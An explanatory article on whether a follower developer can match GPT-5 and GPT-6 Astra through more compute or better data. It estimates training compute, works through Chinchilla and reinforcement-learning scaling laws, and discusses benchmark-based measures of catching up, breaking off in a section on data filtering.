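# Can a follower match GPT-5 and GPT-6 class AI systems with more compute and better data?

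## What it would mean to match GPT-5 or GPT-6

GPT-5 and GPT-6 are large language models from OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT. A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on very large amounts of text. Further training turns it into an assistant that can write software, do mathematics or operate a computer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the first GPT-6 model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026.

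A few companies compete to build the strongest model of this kind. The frontier is the highest level that any publicly known model has reached at a given date, and a follower is a developer whose best model is below the frontier and who is trying to reach it. The obvious things for a follower to buy are more computing power and better training data. Whether these are enough depends partly on how much computing power the leader used, which is surprisingly uncertain, and partly on what counts as a match.

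### Compute, parameters and tokens

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Post-training is all the training after that. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the good ones more likely.

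Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, it is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes its guess (a multiplication and an addition) and four more when the software works out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also written 3.8e25. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, lists the same figure.

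OpenAI publishes neither number for its recent models, so outsiders have to estimate compute without the rule. One way is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. For GPT-4, leaked data pointed to around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 peaks at about 3e14 operations a second, so at full speed that cluster would have done about 6e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1e25, about a third of that, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilization.

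The other way, inferring compute from test scores, is crude. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

### How GPT-5 broke the pattern

Up to GPT-4, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 2e27 FLOP, but OpenAI did not have enough chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would occupy about 800,000 H100s, the successor to the A100, for months. He estimated OpenAI's total stock in early 2025 at around 500,000 GPUs (the processors that do this work), which the company also needed for serving customers and running experiments.

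OpenAI instead built GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilization, that is 1e26 to 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of large models gives a lower figure, 6.4e25, but marks it as low-precision, and the hardware-based estimate looks more reliable. The model was expensive to run and got a cool reception. You believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

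GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made post-training far more productive and produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustrative example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one that cost $200 million to pre-train.

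Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply its new post-training methods to GPT-4.5, which could have produced an even better model. Post-training at that scale requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a bigger model, and good training tasks, which people have to design. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI chose to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, but its account fits what other observers report. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, write that the GPT-5 series is still built on the same pre-trained model as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

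If they are right, GPT-5 took roughly 5e25 FLOP to train. That figure starts from Epoch AI's central estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o and adds 30% for post-training, the upper end of the 1% to 30% range Epoch AI used for OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. The true number could easily be half that or double it. GPT-5 therefore used perhaps two or three times as much compute as GPT-4, rather than the hundred times expected from the old pattern.

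GPT-5's abilities still rose almost as much as GPT-4's had. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given capability with less compute, must account for most of the second jump. Researchers express this progress as a compute multiplier. A method that does with 1 unit of compute what used to take 10 has a multiplier of 10. A model's effective compute is its training compute times all such multipliers. Better data can have a multiplier too, so "more compute" and "better data" can be measured on the same scale.

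Several companies could afford a final training run the size of GPT-5's in 2025, so computing power for that run was not what held them back. But the final run is a small part of the total cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and, according to projections that Epoch AI cites, about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $1.2 billion even at the top of all of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and prices. Much of the rest went on experiments to find out what works, and a follower has to repeat those experiments or learn their results some other way.

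Epoch AI also predicted in that essay that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training started so small that it could expand quickly without adding much to total training compute. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it after eight months. After that, any large increase in post-training also raises total training compute substantially. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good data or training tasks might hinder this scaling.

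### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI describes Astra's training run as its largest. Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it was the "first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", but declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. Astra is a new model, not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said at the press briefing that earlier models had played a major role in supervising the training. He judged the step up from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model, to be larger than the step that had led to Sol.

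OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that at launch the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions. The best rival in OpenAI's table scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

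No compute figure for Astra appears to be public, so what follows is an illustration. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as about 100,000 of the Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Such a chip peaks at about 2.5e15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Assume 35% utilization, in line with GPT-4, and 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds:

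100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.35 × 7.8e6 ≈ 7e26 FLOP

The 90-day training time is the weakest assumption. An unofficial tracking page, *GPT 6*, puts pre-training from about January to July 2026, and a run of 180 days would double the estimate to 1.4e27. Sixty days at 25% utilization would give 3e26. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips do about twice as fast, would raise the estimate.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | At 100× per generation from GPT-4 |
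|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 2.1e25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1e26 to 5e26 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 5e25 | 2e27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 7e26 (3e26 to 1.4e27) | 2e29 |

On these numbers, Epoch AI's prediction was probably right, and Astra used roughly 14 times the compute of GPT-5. That is still far less compute than the old pattern of increases between GPT generations would imply. Astra used 33 times the compute of GPT-4, which is about three quarters of one traditional step between generations, so by compute alone it would be called GPT-4.8. The rest of its lead over GPT-4 came from methods and data.

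### What counts as a match

The simplest test is whether the follower's model gets the same benchmark score. A single benchmark is a poor guide, so Epoch AI combines many into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives ECI scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, OpenAI's own launch table places Astra fourth with 61.2, behind Fable 5.1 with 65.7. Depending on the index, Anthropic had either nearly matched Astra before its release or was already ahead.

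Averages also hide how uneven a model's abilities are. Lee finds Astra well ahead in mathematics but behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. The unevenness can be much greater. Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, almost the same as Astra's 74.1%, but 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 57.9%. Judged on DeepSWE alone, a small model would seem to have caught GPT-6. Under a demanding standard of matching, a follower would have to reach the same level in every area, including on tests it did not target during training.

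The gap between two models can be much larger on a fresh test than on an old one. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%. OpenAI worried that both models might have been trained on those older flaws, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Sol's score fell to 5.5% and Astra's to 39.0%, so Astra's score went from about 1.3 times Sol's to about 7 times. Both models come from the same company, but the same thing can happen to any follower that looks close on an old benchmark.

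Scores also depend on the software around the model. Franzen points out that in August 2026, before Astra existed, Nvidia reported 100% on the public part of ARC-AGI-3 with a system of agents built around a model. OpenAI ran Astra on that benchmark with its own settings. A developer can therefore match a stronger model on a particular test by building good software around a weaker one. That may be all a customer wants, but the developer still has a weaker model.

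Reliability in real work is a harder standard, and even the leading models fall short of it. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the later versions Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to the summary in *Our latest work*, although two of them top the ECI. A follower could match the leader's index score and be noticeably less dependable, or the reverse, and the indices would not show it.

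The last thing to match is the cost of running the model. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *GPT 4.5* lists that model's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable, launched at $10 and $50. Running cost also depends on how many tokens a model needs for a task. *How to Use GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI Model Jensen Huang Called AGI* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Astra only equalled Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 on a coding index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but at less than half the cost per task. A follower that reaches GPT-6's scores at five times the running cost may therefore have matched it for a researcher's purposes, but hardly for a business's.

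### Fixed and moving targets

A follower's lag can be measured in two ways, which people often mix up. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current level. If L(t) is the frontier's level at time t and F(t) is the follower's, the backward-looking lag b satisfies L(t − b) = F(t), and the forward-looking lag f satisfies F(t + f) = L(t).

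Suppose the frontier is at 160 on some index and has been gaining 10 points a year, while the follower is at 150 and gaining 5. The backward-looking lag is one year and the forward-looking lag is two. If the follower were gaining 20 points a year, the forward-looking lag would be six months. The two lags are equal when both sides gain at the same steady rate. Past scores are enough to calculate the backward-looking lag today, but the forward-looking lag is a forecast until the follower reaches 160.

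Changes of pace also complicate the backward-looking figure. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A follower that stayed one year behind throughout would have seen its gap in points nearly double.

GPT-5's August 2025 performance is a fixed target, so any developer that keeps improving will eventually match it. The open questions are when, and how much compute it will take. Better methods reduce the compute needed. If algorithmic progress cut it by a factor of three each year (a round number for illustration), the requirement would fall from GPT-5's estimated 5e25 FLOP to under 6e24 in two years. Followers can also use more compute. A developer with a tenth of Astra's estimated compute would have 7e25 FLOP, more than GPT-5's estimated total.

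Keeping pace with OpenAI or Anthropic is a different problem from matching a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both budgets grew at that rate, a follower with the leader's methods and data but a tenth of its compute would always be training on the scale the leader had reached log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years earlier. It would eventually reach any fixed level, but it would not catch up with the leader unless it grew its compute faster or found improvements in methods or data that the leader lacked. Shared progress in methods would make both companies' effective compute grow faster, so the same tenfold gap would amount to a shorter lag, but it would not eliminate the lag.

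### Kinds of follower

Which of these routes a follower can take depends on its compute budget. Compute-rich late entrants, such as Elon Musk's company xAI, have budgets near the largest in the industry and can pay for a training run on the scale of Astra's. They may lack time and the record of experiments behind the leader's methods. Compute-poor laboratories, with roughly a tenth of the largest budgets or less, cannot afford such a run and have to rely on compute multipliers: better methods, better data, or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

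Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, are found in both groups, because the label describes how a company releases its models, not how much it can spend. Meta had one of the industry's larger budgets when it released Llama, while a number of Chinese laboratories release their models with far less. These releases help everyone else who is behind, since a laboratory that could never afford the pre-training can download the trained model and build on it.

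## Controlled experiments on compute: what more training buys

If a follower trains with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods, its model will be worse. Researchers can measure how much worse by training the same kind of model many times and changing only the amount of compute.

Most of these experiments measure loss, which is a model's error at predicting text. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 0.11 if it was 90%. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

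To find a scaling law, researchers train dozens or hundreds of small models with different numbers of parameters and training tokens, then fit a curve to the final losses. They extend the curve to a much larger run and, in the best experiments, train a model of that size to check the prediction. Developers rely on these curves because they can usually afford the largest run only once and have to choose the model's size before it starts.

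### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, falling by about 11% with every tenfold increase in optimally allocated compute. At a given size, it made little difference whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and built very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

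The advice to grow model size faster than data turned out to be wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found, from over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, that the two should grow at the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers lower it during a run, but Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all its runs, whatever their length. That made short runs look worse than they should have and contributed to the team's conclusion.

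To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later changed the original analysis in several ways and found that its advice still held.

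But one of the three methods in the Chinchilla paper disagreed with the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the same formula again. The new constants implied about 20 tokens per parameter instead of about 70, in line with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the main cause was averaging the errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop too early. The team's original margins of error were also far too narrow, and would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

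### A follower with a tenth of the compute

The formula that both teams fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. The re-fitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

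More training can't reduce E. It can only reduce the other two terms, which together make up the reducible loss. Since compute is C ≈ 6ND, a bigger model on the same budget gets fewer tokens, so one term shrinks while the other grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best balance:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in the same ratio at every budget, which means they shrink at the same rate. For that to happen, N has to grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula gives

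reducible loss = K / C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

where K is a constant. With the re-fitted exponents, γ = 0.1272/0.7136 = 0.178. A developer with a tenth of the compute then has 10^0.178 ≈ 1.51 times the leader's reducible loss. Hoffmann's original exponents, before rounding, give 1.43. Moving both re-fitted exponents up or down by one standard error gives 1.47 to 1.54, so "about one and a half times" is a fairly safe summary.

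As a simple check, the full set of constants gives a best model of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens at Gopher's budget of 5.76e23 FLOP, very close to what Hoffmann's team built. The table applies the constants to a leader with GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute and a follower with a tenth of it, as if both used 2022 methods and data.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7e26 | 7e25 |
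| Best number of parameters | 2.8 trillion | 0.85 trillion |
| Best number of tokens | 42 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Reducible loss | 0.044 | 0.067 |
| Total loss | 1.862 | 1.884 |

The follower's total loss is only 1.2% higher, but the difference adds up over a text. Across 100 tokens, the leader's model gives the correct passage about nine times the probability that the follower's does. Closing the gap also takes a lot of compute, since halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much. However, the next tenfold increase in compute lowers the follower's loss by 0.022 and the leader's by only 0.015. If both keep increasing compute at the same rate, the ratio of their reducible losses stays at 1.51 but the absolute gap narrows.

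The ratio is more trustworthy than the losses in the table. Hoffmann's fixed-budget runs stopped at 3e21 FLOP, so the leader's column extrapolates the curve to more than 200,000 times that compute. The standard error on E alone is 0.03, which is most of the leader's reducible loss. Researchers are also still improving the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's and Hoffmann's versions and usually predicts larger runs better. In one comparison, its error on the furthest predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's when both were fitted to a limited set of runs, but the errors were almost the same when both were fitted to all the runs.

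All of this assumes that the leader and the follower use equally good methods, but Chinchilla shows how quickly that can stop being true. On the re-fitted constants, a developer that divided its compute well between model size and training data could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Once Hoffmann's team had published the rule for doing this, any follower could use it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need several advantages of this size that the leader lacked.

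### Why developers train small models for longer

Few developers now follow the 20-token rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 143 tokens per parameter for Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama, 286 for its successor and about 1,875 for Llama 3 8B. The rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which is proportional to the number of parameters. A company with many users therefore does better to train a smaller model on more data than the rule gives, a practice researchers call overtraining.

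Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2e23 FLOP. A compute-optimal model could have reached the same loss with roughly 1.3e23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much, if the loss formula holds this far from the optimal split between parameters and training tokens. But that model would have had about 34 billion parameters and needed over four times as much compute to run. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model saves enough compute to offset its extra training after reading or generating roughly 11 trillion tokens.

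Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He attributed the reduction partly to the surge in demand after GPT-4's release and partly to reasoning, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees has to be cheap per token. He also thought OpenAI had probably used distillation. He put the chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4 at around 80%. If GPT-5 was built on GPT-4o, however, his estimate implies that it had fewer.

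Overtraining makes a leader's training compute a poor guide to what a follower needs. Suppose a leader uses five times the compute-optimal amount to get a small model that is cheap to serve. A follower that only wants to match its scores can train a larger model with a fifth of the compute, but that model will cost more to run each time someone uses it. A follower that also has to match the leader's prices can't save compute this way. For the same reason, a small overtrained model can look inefficient next to a larger one with the same training compute, even though overtraining was the right choice for its developer.

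### Experiments on reinforcement learning

Pre-training is now only part of the bill. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large experiment on how reinforcement learning scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on about 53,000 maths problems. The team held back 1,000 of the problems and regularly measured how often the model solved them. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

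R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. A and B are unrelated to the constants in the loss formula. The team fitted the curve to the first half of its longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and closely predicted the second half. Even at the chips' full speed, that run would come to 9e23 FLOP, under 2% of GPT-5's estimated total.

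More compute can make up for slow improvement during training but not for a low performance ceiling, so a follower needs to know which choices affect speed and which affect the ceiling. Starting with a larger model raised the ceiling most clearly. A model with far more parameters passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model reason at greater length and using more problems for each update also raised the ceiling, although both slowed improvement early in the run. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Better coordination between the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train the model on them mostly sped up improvement.

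Some of these effects depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one method, ScaleRL, and then undid them one at a time. Most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they reached it. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in these tests, though it still helped the larger one. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) fits this second set of tests better than the first. It classes the training problems, the quality of the grader and the model's architecture as choices that can move the ceiling, and arithmetic precision and the design of the loss function as choices that affect speed.

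Small tests can mislead a laboratory with little compute. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. They therefore compared fitted curves of performance against compute instead of early scores, but fitting a curve still requires a long enough run.

The effect of a tenfold compute gap depends on where the two developers are on the curve. Suppose both start from the same model and B = 2, close to the 2.01 that the team measured for ScaleRL. If the leader uses ten times C_mid and the follower uses C_mid, the leader gets 99% of the possible gain and the follower 50%. If both use ten times as much, the leader gets 99.99% and the follower 99%. Near the ceiling, the leader's extra compute adds almost nothing unless it can raise the ceiling.

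*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how to divide reinforcement learning compute between attempts per problem, problems per step and number of steps. With larger budgets, making more attempts at each problem worked better, but only up to a point. In one series that tested up to 2,048 attempts per problem, 512 remained the best choice. Cheng, Xie and colleagues expect this saturation whenever the model and the set of problems stay fixed. A follower that buys more chips for reinforcement learning will therefore also need new problems.

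A follower will also need a well pre-trained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chess, which small models can play well enough to give informative results. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on puzzles by reinforcement learning. At the highest compute level, pre-training loss predicted the models' ranking on the puzzles almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with total compute, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

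Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. If this holds at the scale of GPT-6, a follower can't do too little pre-training and make up for it in the second stage, because the deficit carries over and slows that stage down. But a frontier run is at least five orders of magnitude larger than these experiments.

Predictions for reinforcement learning also extend over a smaller range of compute than those for pre-training. Researchers haven't settled on the shape of the scaling curve. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a power law to 63 models trained on maths problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that an S-curve and a straight line in log compute both fit the observed range well. Its predictions were very reliable in maths up to twice the observed compute, and noisier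 in coding and planning. Chinchilla, by comparison, was trained with about 190 times the compute of the largest fixed-budget runs used to design it.

### Does reinforcement learning scale poorly?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that returns to reinforcement learning compute are very low. He compares it with inference compute, the compute used to run a model, which grows when the model reasons for longer before answering. His main evidence is two charts of scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart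 for o3, o1's successor, is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord converts this into GPT generations. He cites two estimates that 100 times more training compute, the traditional step between generations, is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, a generation's worth of progress takes 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. He says companies had managed increases on that scale only because they started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point.

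Commenters on a forum copy of Ord's essay, *How Well Does RL Scale*, objected that reinforcement learning raises the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. They argued that GPT-5 with a huge inference budget is much better than GPT-4 with a huge inference budget, so inference isn't a full substitute for training. Ord replied that most of the benefit still comes from the longer reasoning that the training makes possible, and that users pay for this reasoning with every query. He also conceded that his sentence suggesting companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence had come across more strongly than he intended.

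The other objection concerns why the slope is shallow. Ord had linked the poor returns to how little information a model gets from reinforcement learning, where a long attempt may get only a single right-or-wrong grade. A commenter pointed out that if this makes learning 10,000 times less efficient throughout training, it shifts the curve against log compute sideways without making it flatter. The curve flattens only if efficiency gets worse as training goes on. The commenter gave some reasons this might happen, including that attempts get longer as tasks get harder. Ord accepted the point and agreed that longer attempts were part of the explanation, noting that they grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 in the training of DeepSeek's R1. If attempt length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times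 the compute allows only 10 times the steps, which alone would halve the slope.

The commenter accepted that the effect was real but guessed that reinforcement learning needs only 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, against Ord's 3, partly because companies had so far expanded compute faster than the supply of good problems. A traditional generation would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

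Ord's rough ratio between the two kinds of compute looks credible for the models he examined, but the millionfold figure depends on a chain of uncertain conversions. Khatri and colleagues' results also suggest that the slope isn't fixed, since better methods changed both how fast performance improved and where it levelled off. Astra doesn't resolve the question because OpenAI hasn't said how it divided the compute between the two stages.

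Poor returns to reinforcement learning would help followers. By Ord's figures, ten times more reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as three times more inference. A follower with an equally good pre-trained model but a tenth of the leader's reinforcement learning compute could therefore match the leader's answers by letting its model reason three times as long. The follower's users would pay for the extra inference, and this would work only on problems where longer reasoning still helps.

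### From loss to benchmark scores

Buyers care about what a model can do rather than its loss. Predicting benchmark scores from loss is harder than predicting loss from compute, partly because scores have limits. A score can't fall below zero (or the level of guessing) or rise above 100%, so it can't keep improving by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Benchmarks also contain problems of varying difficulty. With little training compute, a model fails nearly all of them. As compute grows, it solves the many problems of middling difficulty, and the score climbs steeply. The curve flattens again when only the hardest problems are left.

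The rise from 20% to 80% that Ord describes over a hundredfold increase in compute implies that each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. If that rate holds, successive tenfold increases raise the score from 20% to 50%, 80%, 94% and 98.5%. A tenfold increase therefore adds 30 points in the middle of the curve but less than 5 near the top. So the gap between two models can look small on an old benchmark, where both score near the top, and large on a new one, even if neither has trained on the test material.

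As models improve, their success rates rise more steeply on long tasks. If a task takes 30 steps and one error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 0.1% of such tasks. A model at 90% per step finishes 4%, one at 97% finishes 40% and one at 99% finishes 74%. Someone who tested only the first two models could conclude that the task was out of reach. Small runs predict such abilities badly because nearly all their scores are close to zero, which gives little hint of when scores will start to rise. Shen and colleagues also note that a run has to come close to its ceiling before anyone can estimate the ceiling reliably.

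A different measure can sometimes restore a smooth curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained programs to play two video games at different compute levels. The average game score didn't extrapolate well. They then compared the programs in pairs, counted which scored higher on each of a fixed set of levels, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The ratings rose steadily with log compute, and the trend from small runs gave good predictions at up to 100 times their compute. In one game, each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means beating the weaker program about 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues still doubt that every task has a scaling law, because the best model size in the other game did not always grow with compute.

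Even a good scaling curve describes only one training recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models trained with similar compute differ widely in reasoning, following instructions and answering specialist questions, partly because of post-training and the choice of data. It therefore estimates the highest score attainable with a given pre-training budget and checks whether later models exceed it. A follower with less compute than the leader can still score higher on a benchmark if it gets close to its own limit and the leader does not.

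## Controlled experiments on data: how far better data replaces compute

A follower that can't afford more compute can try to make its model learn more from each token. Developers refine training data by removing duplicates, filtering out poor text, choosing how much to take from each source, rewriting existing text, generating new text with a model, and building tasks for reinforcement learning.

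Researchers measure how much better data helps by training the same model by the same method on two datasets. Suppose the model scores as well after 50 billion tokens of dataset A as it does after 150 billion tokens of dataset B. At a fixed model size, training compute is proportional to tokens, so A has a compute multiplier of 3 over B. The multiplier depends as much on B as on A, and many of the largest multipliers come from comparisons with a poor B.

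### Filtering and removing duplicates

Most pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) took 240 trillion tokens from it, kept the training recipe constant and ran 416 experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The best filter they found was a simple classifier that looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it to tell ordinary web pages from answers to instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain terms, then kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. Depending on the details of the filter, a 7-billion-parameter model scored from 35% to 44% on MMLU, an exam of academic knowledge. Human judgements of quality helped little in choosing pages.

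Li and colleagues then combined the filtered text with some code and mathematics and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times the compute. The two models performed about equally across 53 tests, though Li and colleagues' model was weaker at code and mathematics.

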